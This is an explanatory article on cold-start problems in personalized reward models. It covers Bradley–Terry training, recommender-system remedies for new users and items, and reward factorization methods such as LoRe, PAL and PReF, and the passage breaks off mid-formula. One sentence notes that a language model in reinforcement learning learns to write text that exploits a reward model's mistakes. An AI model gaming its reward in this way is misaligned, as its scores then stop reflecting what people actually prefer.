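# The cold-start problem in reward models: new raters and unfamiliar questions

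## What a cold start means for a reward model

A reward model scores a response from an AI system, and developers treat the score as a prediction of how much people will like the response. The model learns from comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two responses to it and the one a particular person preferred. The people who make these judgments are the raters, whom papers also call annotators, labelers, evaluators or users. A cold start occurs when a reward model has to predict preferences for a rater, a population or a kind of question on which it has little or no data. The term comes from research on recommender systems, where a film service, for example, has little or no data on a customer who has just signed up.

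### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a method that is still standard. They collected pairs of short summaries of the same Reddit post and paid people to pick the better one. They trained a reward model to predict these picks, then used its scores to train the model that writes the summaries.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y on prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such scores into a probability:

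P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to minimize, on average over all the comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

A score gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if it favors the response the rater preferred and 2.13 if it favors the other one, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

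*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) works through a real comparison in which a participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer, and training on that comparison widens the gap between the two answers' reward scores in its favour. Liu and colleagues point out that only this gap matters. Adding five points to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

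Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. In both uses the scores stand in for a human judge, so if they misrepresent somebody's taste, the system will write or select responses that person likes less.

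### What pooling does to disagreement

Most reward models are pooled, meaning developers train a single model on everyone's comparisons and ignore who made them. This amounts to assuming that all raters judge by the same standard.

Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. A pooled model gives each response a single score that is the same for every rater. If it scores A higher, it predicts seven raters correctly, and if it scores B higher, it predicts only three correctly. Its accuracy on this pair therefore cannot exceed 70%, and more data from the same population will not raise that limit. When 70% of the comparisons favour A, the average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which is a gap of about 0.85. At that gap the model has learned the vote share exactly, but it still mispredicts the three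 raters who prefer B.

An even split is worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The two comparisons pull the scores in opposite directions, so the scores end up roughly equal and the model cannot predict which response either user prefers.

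A personalized reward model, whose score depends on the rater as well as on the prompt and response, could in principle predict all ten raters' choices correctly. Whether it can in practice depends on why they disagree. Seven raters may firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or all ten may find the choice hard and each pick A 70% of the time. One comparison from each rater can't distinguish these cases, but in the second there is no personal taste to learn, and no model can average more than 70% accuracy. Some statistical methods multiply the score gap by a reliability number for each rater, so that a careless rater's choices are treated as close to random. This is a sensible correction for carelessness, but a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so it doesn't account for differences in taste.

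### Four kinds of cold start

Data can run short on the side of the rater, on the side of the question, or on both.

The mildest case is a new rater from a familiar population. The model has no comparisons from this person, but it has many from similar people on similar questions. These at least show which tastes are common, so predicting the majority's choice is a reasonable start.

Raters from a new population are harder for the model because their tastes may be rare or absent among the training raters. Its errors are also likely to run in the same direction for everyone in the group. For instance, if a model is trained only on English speakers, speakers of other languages may have expectations of a polite or complete answer that differ from anything in its data.

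A new kind of question can cause trouble even when the rater is familiar. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this case in *PRISM-X*. They had preference data from 530 people on open-ended, value-laden and controversial conversations, and they brought the same people back to discuss topics including their emotional wellbeing, which the earlier study had not assigned as a topic. A person's preferences among political answers may be a poor guide to how that person wants an AI system to respond to grief.

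Finally, both the rater and the question may be new, in which case the model lacks both kinds of data. These cases need different remedies. A model can learn what a new rater likes from a few of that rater's comparisons. Those comparisons will help much less if the model cannot tell good answers from bad in an unfamiliar subject, where comparisons from almost anyone would help. New populations and new kinds of question are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

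Cold starts differ in how much the model knows about the rater. In zero-shot prediction, the model has nothing from the rater. In few-shot prediction, the rater first supplies a handful of comparisons, the few-shot examples, and the model adapts to them. The literature uses the same words for both. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses "cold start" for the stage before a system has observed any choices, when it can rely only on prior assumptions about the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) also begins with no history for the user, but its system may ask some questions before it predicts. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on "unseen users", but a footnote explains that these users provide a few examples at test time. Most published results on unseen raters are few-shot results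 of this sort, so they don't show how a model would do on a rater's very first question. The personalized system in *PRISM-X* has an explicit zero-shot fallback, which substitutes a generic profile learned from everyone in the training data when the user is unknown.

### The three usual datasets

Three datasets carry most of the evidence, and they differ in ways that affect what a good result on each is worth.

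PRISM is the most varied of these datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they live. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

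Kirk and colleagues found that participants in PRISM had different preferences even when they asked practically the same thing. One cluster of prompts, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven irreligious people. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside three others picked at random.

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a test on new raters is also a test on new questions. The subjects are usually familiar, since 70% of the opening prompts fall into 22 topics. A pooled model also has more information about individual raters than the example of the ten raters suggests, because the prompt it receives carries some information about who wrote it. For example, women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about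 elections.

Reddit TL;DR is the dataset of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Later researchers discard raters with fewer than 50 judgments, which leaves 40 people. Cai and colleagues count about 3,750 comparisons per person, or about 150,000 in total. The original paper counts only 64,832, but that excludes its evaluation data, which the later totals presumably include. This is a lot of data per person, but from few people. Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labelers on shared examples, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the lowest performers. That is good practice for measuring the quality of a summary, but it makes the dataset less suitable for studying personal taste because it removes some of the disagreement that a personalized model is supposed to predict.

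Even so, the labelers agreed with each other only 72% of the time, which gives a rough ceiling for pooled models. If 70% of raters prefer one summary, two raters drawn at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. By the same calculation, 72% agreement means that a perfect pooled model would reach about 83% accuracy if every pair of summaries divided raters to the same degree, and 72% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The pooled model that Cai and colleagues trained reached 68%. Some of its errors may therefore have nothing to do with personal taste, since a model could avoid them by predicting the majority better.

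*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated raters instead of people. It collects eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts, and ten existing reward models score every response. Each simulated rater has ten weights that add up to one, and its score for a response is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores. A setting called α controls how evenly the weights are spread. When α is very small, nearly all of a rater's weight is on one reward model, so the population splits into about ten types. As α grows, the weights even out and the raters become alike.

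Simulation can provide any number of raters, but Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to represent human behaviour faithfully. PersonalLLM is easier than real life in two ways. First, the simulated raters always choose consistently, and the usual tests ask them to choose between their highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a pooled model scored 90% on PersonalLLM at its most diverse setting and 60% on PRISM. Evidently the simulated raters agree about most of these pairs, even when α is set to make their preferences differ. Second, the simulated preferences are weighted sums of shared scores, exactly the form that several personalized reward models assume for real people. PersonalLLM can show that such a model works when its assumption is true, but not that the assumption holds for humans.

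### How the tests work

Researchers usually split the raters at random into two equal groups, seen and unseen. They train the part of the model that all raters share only on comparisons from the seen group. They then adapt the model to each unseen rater using a few of that person's comparisons (the few-shot examples) and test it on others from the same person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol in this form, and later papers follow it with variations.

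| Dataset | Seen raters | Unseen raters | Training comparisons per seen rater | Few-shot examples per unseen rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, in *LoRe* | 643 | 643 | about 4 | about 4 |
| PRISM, in Lee and colleagues | 623 | 623 | about 9 | about 10 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 9 |

The scarcity on TL;DR is artificial, since the researchers hold back most of what each rater supplied. On PRISM it is real.

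The measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. The size of the score gap does not count, so a model that scores the preferred response slightly higher gets the same credit as one that scores it much higher. Papers average accuracy differently. Cai and colleagues compute it for each rater and then take the mean, so every rater counts equally, while Lee and colleagues average over comparisons, which gives more weight to raters with more test data.

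A random division draws seen and unseen raters from the same population, so it tests the mildest kind of cold start. With PRISM, the test also includes new prompts. A high score on unseen raters does not show how well the model would do with people from a group missing from the data, or on a kind of question that nobody in the training set asked.

The figures are also hard to compare across papers. On PRISM, pooled models trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss averaged 62.5% in *LoRe*, 64.4% in Cai and colleagues and 60.1% in Lee and colleagues, but the starting language models and data preparation differed. The gaps between these averages are as large as many of the gains that papers report for personalization. Personalized models are therefore best compared with the pooled model in the same paper. Cai and colleagues found that most of the personalized methods they tested improved on their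 pooled model only slightly or not at all.

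## How recommender systems predict for new users and new items

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like films, products or songs, and recommends the ones with the highest predictions. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, divide the methods into two families. Content filtering uses descriptions. For the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the system can match a song to listeners as soon as they have scored it. Collaborative filtering uses only users' past behaviour. If two users have rated many films alike, one user's ratings help to predict the other's. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it has no data on new users or items.

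### Why a newcomer has no usable vector

Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a rating in the few cells where a user has rated a film. Matrix factorization, a common form of collaborative filtering, predicts the empty cells. It gives each user u a list of numbers, the vector p_u, and each film i a vector q_i of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. Each position in the vectors is called a factor. One factor might separate comedies from dramas, though many have no obvious meaning. The film's number shows how strongly it has the factor, and the user's number shows how much that user likes it. The predicted rating is

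rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_u is the same for user u's ratings. The dot product q_i · p_u multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than that, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less. The first three terms add up to 3.9 stars, and the dot product then adjusts this prediction for Joe's taste.

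Training adjusts the vectors and offsets to minimize the sum of the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors and the squares of all the offsets. It makes the model less likely to overfit to a few ratings.

A user with no ratings contributes no squared errors, so only the penalty affects that user's numbers, and it is smallest when they are all zero. The prediction becomes μ + b_i, roughly the film's average rating, which is sensible but not personalized. A film with no ratings also gets zeros, so its prediction becomes μ + b_u. This is the same for every new film, so the model cannot rank one above another.

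### Recommending what is popular

The simplest remedy for a new user is to recommend whatever other people like, and it works better than one might expect. Cortes (2018), in *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization*, tested it alongside other methods on MovieLens 1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. Each method ranked the films that each user had rated. The measure, NDCG@5, grades the top five films in each ranking and gives a perfect order a score of 1.

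On familiar users and films, a random order scored 0.606, ordering by average rating scored 0.786, and matrix factorization scored 0.817. Ordering by average rating gives everyone the same list, yet it achieved 86% of matrix factorization's improvement over a random order. For new users, ordering by average rating scored 0.758 and a random order scored 0.519. A personalized method should therefore have to beat the average rating, since a random order is easy to beat.

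A recommender system cannot use popularity to make predictions about a new film, because nobody has rated it. Aharon, Koren and colleagues (2017) explain in *Expediting exploration by attribute-to-feature mapping for cold-start recommendations* that many commercial systems use random exploration, recommending some new items at random and waiting for feedback. The alternative is to use information available about an item before anyone has tried it.

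### Predicting from content and attributes

Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, predicted interest in unrated films from their casts. Their model assumes that each person has a mixture of hidden tastes and that each taste goes with certain actors:

P(p, a) = Σ_z P(p) P(z | p) P(a | z)

Here p is a person, a is an actor and z is a hidden taste. Each film that a person had rated supplied one training example for each of its leading actors. For a new film, the researchers held the trained probabilities fixed and used the cast to estimate which tastes the film suited, a step called folding in. They compared the model with a simple method, the naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each actor. They trained a separate classifier for each person. These classifiers can also handle new films, but they learn nothing from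 other people's ratings. *Metadata Embeddings for User and Item Cold-start Recommendations* (2015) makes the same criticism of content-based methods in general.

Schein and colleagues used data on 943 people and 1,682 films, and kept 331 of the films out of training. They pointed out that a system can be tested on predicting whether a person will rate a film, whether the person will both rate it and like it, or whether someone who has rated it liked it. They tested the first and last. They scored the predictions in two ways. A global score puts all pairs of people and films in one ranking, so a system can make most of its recommendations to a few people. A per-customer score requires the same number of recommendations for everyone. Random guessing gets 0.5 on both.

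Simple rules beat the learned models on the global scores. In predicting who would rate a film, a rule that listed the most active users first scored 0.747, and the cast model scored 0.743. In predicting who would like a film, each person's own average rating scored 0.662, ahead of naive Bayes at 0.632 and the cast model at 0.478. The cast model had learned only from which films people rated, not from the ratings themselves. But both simple rules give a person the same score for every film, so neither can beat 0.5 on the per-customer score. On that measure, the cast model scored 0.637 on the first task and naive Bayes scored 0.598 on the second.

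A system may therefore get a good global score simply by identifying active or generous users. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, avoids this problem because the same rater judges both responses, so the rater's generosity doesn't help predict which one they prefer.

Content can also supply the missing vectors directly. *Learning Attribute-to-Feature Mappings for Cold-Start Recommendations* describes a way to map attributes, such as a user's age and occupation or a film's genre, to the factors of a trained factorization model. The attributes of a new user or item then yield a vector that works in the ordinary prediction formula. Cortes tested a related design in which each vector is the sum of a part computed from attributes and an offset learned from ratings. The offset is zero for a new user or item, leaving only the attribute part. He also tested models that factorize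 the ratings and attributes together. The user attributes were age group, gender, occupation and region, and the film attributes were 50 numbers summarizing 1,128 descriptive tags.

| Test ratings | Random order | Average rating | Best model with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar users and films | 0.606 | 0.786 | 0.821 |
| New users | 0.519 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| New films | 0.569 | unavailable | 0.772 |
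| New users and new films | 0.570 | unavailable | 0.730 |

For new users, demographic attributes improved the score by less than 0.01 over using the average rating, and one model did worse than the average. For new films, where the only alternative was a random order, attributes improved the score by 0.2. Descriptions were therefore much more useful for films than for users, at least when users were described only by a few census categories. Cortes concludes that predictions were better for new users than for new films, but the table offers little support for this, and its rows are hard to compare because they use different ratings.

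A model trained on both ratings and content may learn to make too little use of the content, since ratings are usually more informative. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025) survey the remedies in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. One, DropoutNet, removes the rating-based inputs for randomly chosen users and items during training, so the model learns to predict from content alone.

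### Fitting a new user's vector from a few ratings

Once a new user has rated something, the system can estimate that user's vector without retraining the whole model. It keeps every film's vector fixed and looks only for the user vector that best explains the new ratings. With the film vectors fixed, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

p_u = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀe

Each row of Q is the vector of a film the user has rated, I is the identity matrix, and e lists how far each rating differs from μ + b_i + b_u.

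Suppose there are two factors, how comic a film is and how violent it is. A gentle comedy has the vector (1, 0), a violent comedy (1, 1) and a violent drama (0, 1). Set λ to 1 and b_u to 0. The new user first rates the gentle comedy one star above its average. The best vector for the user is then (0.5, 0), which suggests a mild liking for comedy but gives no information about violence. Next the user rates the violent comedy one star below its average. The best vector becomes (0.2, −0.6), which suggests that the user disliked the violence. The table gives the predicted adjustment to each film's average rating.

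| Film | After one rating | After two ratings | After two ratings, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle comedy (1, 0) | +0.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Violent comedy (1, 1) | +0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Violent drama (0, 1) | 0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Without the penalty, the vector is (1, −2). It reproduces both ratings exactly, but it also predicts that the user will rate the violent drama two stars below its average, and two ratings are weak evidence for such a large difference. The penalty makes the prediction less extreme.

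A real model might have 40 factors and only five ratings from a new user. Five ratings cannot determine 40 numbers, so the penalty largely determines their values, and predictions stay close to the film averages except where the ratings provide evidence. Services therefore often ask new users to rate a few films at the start, and the choice of films matters.

### How many ratings standard methods need

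For years MovieLens required new users to rate 15 films before it made personal recommendations. GroupLens, the research group behind the site, wanted to know whether fewer ratings would be enough. In *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, Kluver and Konstan (2014) used MovieLens 1M, a dataset in which every user has at least 20 ratings. They gave the algorithms only 1 to 19 ratings from each test user and checked the predictions against ratings they had hidden.

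They tested three common algorithms. UserUser finds people whose ratings are similar to the user's and predicts from their ratings of the film. ItemItem predicts from the user's own ratings of similar films. Funk SVD is a form of matrix factorization. They also tested two baselines: the film's average rating, and that average adjusted for how generously the user tends to rate.

Funk SVD needed four ratings from a new user to predict more accurately than the baseline, and UserUser needed nine. ItemItem had still not beaten the baseline at 19 ratings, although it was widely used commercially. UserUser also tended to recommend films so obscure that the researchers could not find enough ratings to judge whether the users would have liked them. Kluver and Konstan advised using a baseline for anyone with fewer than four ratings.

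GroupLens also reported that Funk SVD appeared to give the least personalized recommendations of the three. This probably helped it do well, because a method that stays near the average until it has evidence makes fewer bad mistakes with new users, as the small example suggests.

The four-rating threshold comes from the harder baseline, which adjusts for generosity. That adjustment improves predictions of star ratings but leaves the order of the films unchanged, so it would not help predict a comparison between them. Against the plain average, the best algorithm needed two or three ratings on most measures. These numbers are encouragingly small, but they come from people rating films they had chosen to watch, and the system had already learned the film vectors from hundreds of thousands of other ratings.

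### Learning a better starting point

Fitting a vector from zero treats a new user as average until the ratings show otherwise. Meta-learning looks for a starting point from which a few ratings lead quickly to good predictions. In *MeLU*, Lee, Im and colleagues (2019) did this with a neural network, using a general algorithm called MAML. They split each training user's ratings into a support set and a query set. They trained the network for a few steps on the support set, then measured the adapted network's error on the query set. They changed the network's starting weights to reduce that error, and repeated the process over many users. For a new user, the few available ratings serve as the support set.

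MeLU adapts only the network's last layers to each user and keeps the representations of users and items fixed, much as the least-squares method keeps film vectors fixed. On two datasets, its average error was at least 5.92% lower than that of two comparison models.

Later comparisons were less favourable to meta-learning. *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?* (Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues, 2023) compared it with standard models on four datasets. Meta-learning models receive a new user's ratings at test time, so a fair comparison has to give standard models the same ratings. Earlier researchers did this by training the standard models further on those ratings. Buffelli and colleagues instead supplied the ratings as additional inputs and tuned the models. They also added a simple model of their own that summarizes the available information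 about a user, and tested all of these against MeLU and several other meta-learning models.

Their results depend on the type of cold start. For new users and familiar items, a meta-learning model came first on three of the four datasets, though one of those leads was only 0.002. For new users and new items, a model without meta-learning came first on three of the four. No meta-learning model was consistently good. MAMO, for example, had the top score for new users on MovieLens and Yelp but the lowest on a dataset of books. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022) reports that MeLU also did badly in every test on a sparse dataset of CD ratings, possibly because it had overfitted.

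Buffelli and colleagues also object that a model of this kind has to compute or store adapted parameters for each user, which makes it hard to process many users at once. A system that only fits a short vector for each user largely avoids this problem.

### Generative recommenders and the harder case of new items

Language models already contain a great deal of information about products, films and games, so they might cope better with new users and items. Generative recommenders apply this idea by taking the list of items a user has chosen and generating an identifier for the next one, token by token. In *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran eight such systems and two older neural recommenders under the same conditions, using data on toys from Amazon, short videos from MicroLens and games from Steam.

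To create new users, they held out 10% of the users from training and gave the models between 1 and 10 of each person's past choices. New items were those that appeared in the test data but never in training. The measure, Recall@10, is the share of cases in which the user's actual next choice was among the ten items recommended. These are the results on MicroLens for four of the systems, which identify items in different ways:

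| System | Item identifier | Familiar users and items | New users | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (older) | Learned vector | 8.4% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| P5 | Number | 4.9% | 3.5% | 0% |
| TID | Title | 4.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| OneRec | Code learned from content | 8.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Across the three datasets, OneRec lost about a quarter of its accuracy on new users and more than 90% on new items. The way items were identified made the largest difference. P5 had never seen the numbers assigned to new items and never recommended one successfully. Titles worked best for new items because a language model can make sense of an unfamiliar title, but they worked less well than OneRec's codes for familiar items.

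Codes learned from content fail on new items partly because of how the models generate them, according to Zhang and colleagues. A typical code has three tokens, and the system permits only sequences that belong to a real item. In the codes they examined, the model could choose among 256 tokens at the first position, about 35 at the second and 1.3 at the third. If it begins with tokens that were common in training, it has almost no chance of reaching a new item. Reducing the number of possible tokens from 256 to 32 doubled recall on new items, but only from 0.34% to 0.68%, and it reduced recall on familiar ones. That test used the Amazon data, which had 48 new items, so the doubling may reflect only a few successes.

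Larger language models improved all the results slightly but did not close the gap, and reinforcement learning after the usual training made new-item results slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues also describe DiffGRM, which generates its codes in parallel, as competitive on new items, but in their results it found fewer new items on all three datasets than the other systems that use learned codes. A more serious limitation is that the study has no popularity baseline, so although recommendations for new users remained fairly accurate, it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from personalization.

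### What carries over to reward models

A new rater corresponds to a new user, and a newly written response corresponds to a new item. New items are an occasional problem for a film service but a constant one for a reward model, because language models write fresh responses to almost every prompt. In PRISM, for instance, they wrote each answer for one participant, who was the only person to rate it. A table of raters and responses would have one entry in nearly every column, far too few to learn a vector for each response. A reward model must therefore use the text to represent each response, as a content filter does.

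The matrix factorization formula can be adapted to this:

r_u(x, y) = b(x, y) + p_u · φ(x, y)

A language model reads prompt x and response y and computes a general score b and a vector φ, which replaces the film's vector. The rater's vector p_u has the same role as before. If p_u is zero, only the general score remains, and the system acts as a pooled reward model, the counterpart of recommending popular films. When a rater supplies a few comparisons, the system can fit p_u while keeping b and φ fixed. Several personalized reward models work roughly this way.

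Comparisons provide less information than ratings, however. In the film example, two ratings provided evidence about both comedy and violence. If the user had only said that the gentle comedy was better than the violent one, that comparison would provide evidence only about violence, because the difference between the two films' vectors is (0, −1). Similarly, a rater's few comparisons provide evidence only about the ways in which the paired responses differ. The MovieLens figure of two or three ratings is therefore probably optimistic for reward models.

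The collapse of generative recommenders on new items is too pessimistic a guide to reward models, which only have to score the text they receive, not generate an item's code or pick it out of a catalogue. But the set of possible texts is unlimited, which makes the problem harder in other ways. Unlike a film, a response is good or bad only in relation to a prompt. Random exploration is also much less useful, because the exact response that received feedback may never appear again. And while films do not change to suit a recommender's errors, a language model in reinforcement learning learns to write whatever scores highly, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

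A reward model that can read an answer may still judge it badly. A cast list helped Schein and colleagues predict ratings for a new film because people had rated other films with the same actors. On an unfamiliar subject, a reward model's training comparisons may never have shown which features make an answer good, and fitting p_u to a new rater's few comparisons does not change b or φ.

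## Shared reward components with a few weights for each rater

A new rater's handful of comparisons is far too little data to train a whole scoring function. Reward factorization reduces what has to be learned. It assumes that all raters judge responses by the same few scoring functions and differ only in how much each function counts. Rater i's score for response y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

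The functions R_1 to R_B are the basis rewards, which all raters share, and the numbers in w_i are the rater weights. One basis reward might give high scores to concise answers and another to formal ones. A rater who mostly wants brevity would then have a large weight on the first and a small weight on the second. Developers learn the basis rewards from the seen raters. For a new rater, they keep the basis rewards fixed and fit only the weights. This method is matrix factorization adapted to text, without the separate general score b.

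### How LoRe learns the basis rewards

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, is one of the simplest versions. It starts with an existing pooled reward model and removes the final layer. For each prompt and response, the rest of the model outputs an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix A with B rows turns the embedding into B basis rewards:

R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

Training leaves the embeddings alone and adjusts A together with the weights of all the seen raters. It minimizes

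Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ −log σ(w_i · [R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)])

where the inner sum runs over rater i's n_i comparisons. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a personal score in place of the pooled one. Dividing by n_i gives every rater the same influence, however many comparisons each supplied. Nobody specifies what the basis rewards should measure. If some raters keep choosing short answers and others keep choosing long ones, the loss falls when the basis rewards pick up length.

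For a new rater, LoRe freezes A and minimizes the same loss over that rater's weights alone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form and points out that this step is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima.

LoRe also requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one (a simplex constraint), so a rater's score is a weighted average of the basis rewards. If every basis reward scores response A above response B, LoRe predicts that every possible rater prefers A. Because weights can't be negative, a population that disagrees about length needs one basis reward that favours long answers and another that favours short ones. With a single basis reward, everyone's weight is one and LoRe becomes a pooled model.

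The method has few parameters to learn. With ten basis rewards and 1,000 seen raters, A contains 40,960 parameters and the raters' weights add 10,000. Bose and colleagues chose the number of basis rewards by trying values from 2 to 50 on held-out data.

### What one or two comparisons can settle

Suppose there are two basis rewards and a new rater has weights (w, 1 − w). In the rater's first comparison, the preferred response scores 1 point lower than the other on the first basis reward and 2 points higher on the second. The score differences are (−1, +2), and the personal margin in favour of the preferred response is

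−w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 3w

The loss falls as the margin grows, and the margin is largest at w = 0. A single comparison therefore pushes the estimate to w = 0, which gives the first basis reward no weight. The comparison is weak evidence for such an extreme estimate, since any w below 0.67 predicts the choice correctly.

In the second comparison the differences are (+1.5, −0.5), so the margin is

1.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = 2w − 0.5

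At w = 0 this is −0.5, and the model gives only a 38% chance to the choice the rater made. Any w above 0.25 would have predicted that choice. The sum of the two losses is lowest at w ≈ 0.37, where 3σ(3w − 2) = 2σ(0.5 − 2w).

A prior would have prevented the jump to the corner. Suppose the seen raters' weights average 0.5, and add the penalty (w − 0.5)² to the loss:

| Comparisons so far | w without the penalty | w with the penalty |
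|---|---|---|
| None | undetermined | 0.50 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.37 | 0.42 |

With the penalty, a model fitted to the first comparison gives nearly even odds on the second, which is about right for a rater who has made one choice. LoRe's loss for new raters has no such penalty. The simplex constraint keeps the weights within bounds but does not favour typical values over extreme ones. Lee and colleagues make the related criticism that factorization methods usually estimate each new rater's weights in isolation, even though the seen raters' weights show which tastes are common.

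### Ideal points and unconstrained weights

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from an older idea in psychology, the ideal point. They place responses in a space where similar ones lie close together, and each rater has a favourite location in it. The nearer a response is to that location, the higher its score:

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − v_i‖²

Here f is a learned function that gives the response's location, v_i is the rater's ideal point, and the double bars denote distance. An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. For example, a rater whose ideal summary has 100 words will prefer it to one of 40 or 300 words, whereas a score that only rises or falls with length always favours the shortest or longest summary.

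If every rater had a separate ideal point, fitting a new rater would take a lot of data. PAL therefore learns K prototype points from the seen raters and represents each rater's ideal point as a weighted average of them, with the same simplex constraint on the weights as in LoRe. For a new rater, the model again has to learn only a short list of weights.

The two methods are similar. Multiplying out the negative squared distance gives −‖f‖² + 2f · v_i − ‖v_i‖². The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels, leaving a general score plus a dot product between f and the rater's vector. Chen and colleagues also offer a version called PAL-B, in which the ideal varies with the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their formula.

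*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) removes the simplex constraint. In its method, PReF, a weight can be any number, including a negative one for a rater who dislikes what the basis reward measures. This makes training less stable because many factorizations give identical predictions. For example, the two basis rewards could be conciseness and formality, or they could be the sum and difference of those two. A rater who cares only about conciseness has weights (1, 0) in the first case and (½, ½) in the second. So a single basis reward need not correspond to any recognizable quality.

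To reduce the instability, PReF finds a starting point with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for approximating a table by a few factors, and adds a penalty on the squared weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either one, results varied more between training runs.

The starting point requires a table of several raters' judgments on the same pairs of responses. Few datasets of human preferences have this overlap. PRISM has none, so the researchers used language models to simulate 50 raters' judgments for each prompt. Most of the evidence for PReF therefore comes from simulated raters. On this data, with 40 comparisons from each new rater, using more than six basis rewards brought little improvement.

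PReF also applies its penalty when it fits a new rater's weights. Without it, the first comparison in the example would push the weights towards infinity in the direction (−1, 2), since larger weights would always make the margin larger. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a typical rater, so after one comparison the fitted weights are a multiple of (−1, 2) however strong the penalty is. The penalty therefore reduces the model's confidence without changing which response the model prefers in any pair. A penalty centred on the seen raters' average would change both, so it would be more useful at the very start.

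### Why few weights need few comparisons

Chen and colleagues worked out how the number of comparisons needed from each rater depends on the number of prototypes, K. If each rater has a separate ideal point, this number is proportional to the length of the embedding, D, according to earlier theory, and D may be in the thousands. With K prototypes, the model learns the space and the prototypes from all the seen raters' comparisons together, and the number needed from each rater is proportional only to K.

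For unseen raters, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most roughly

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

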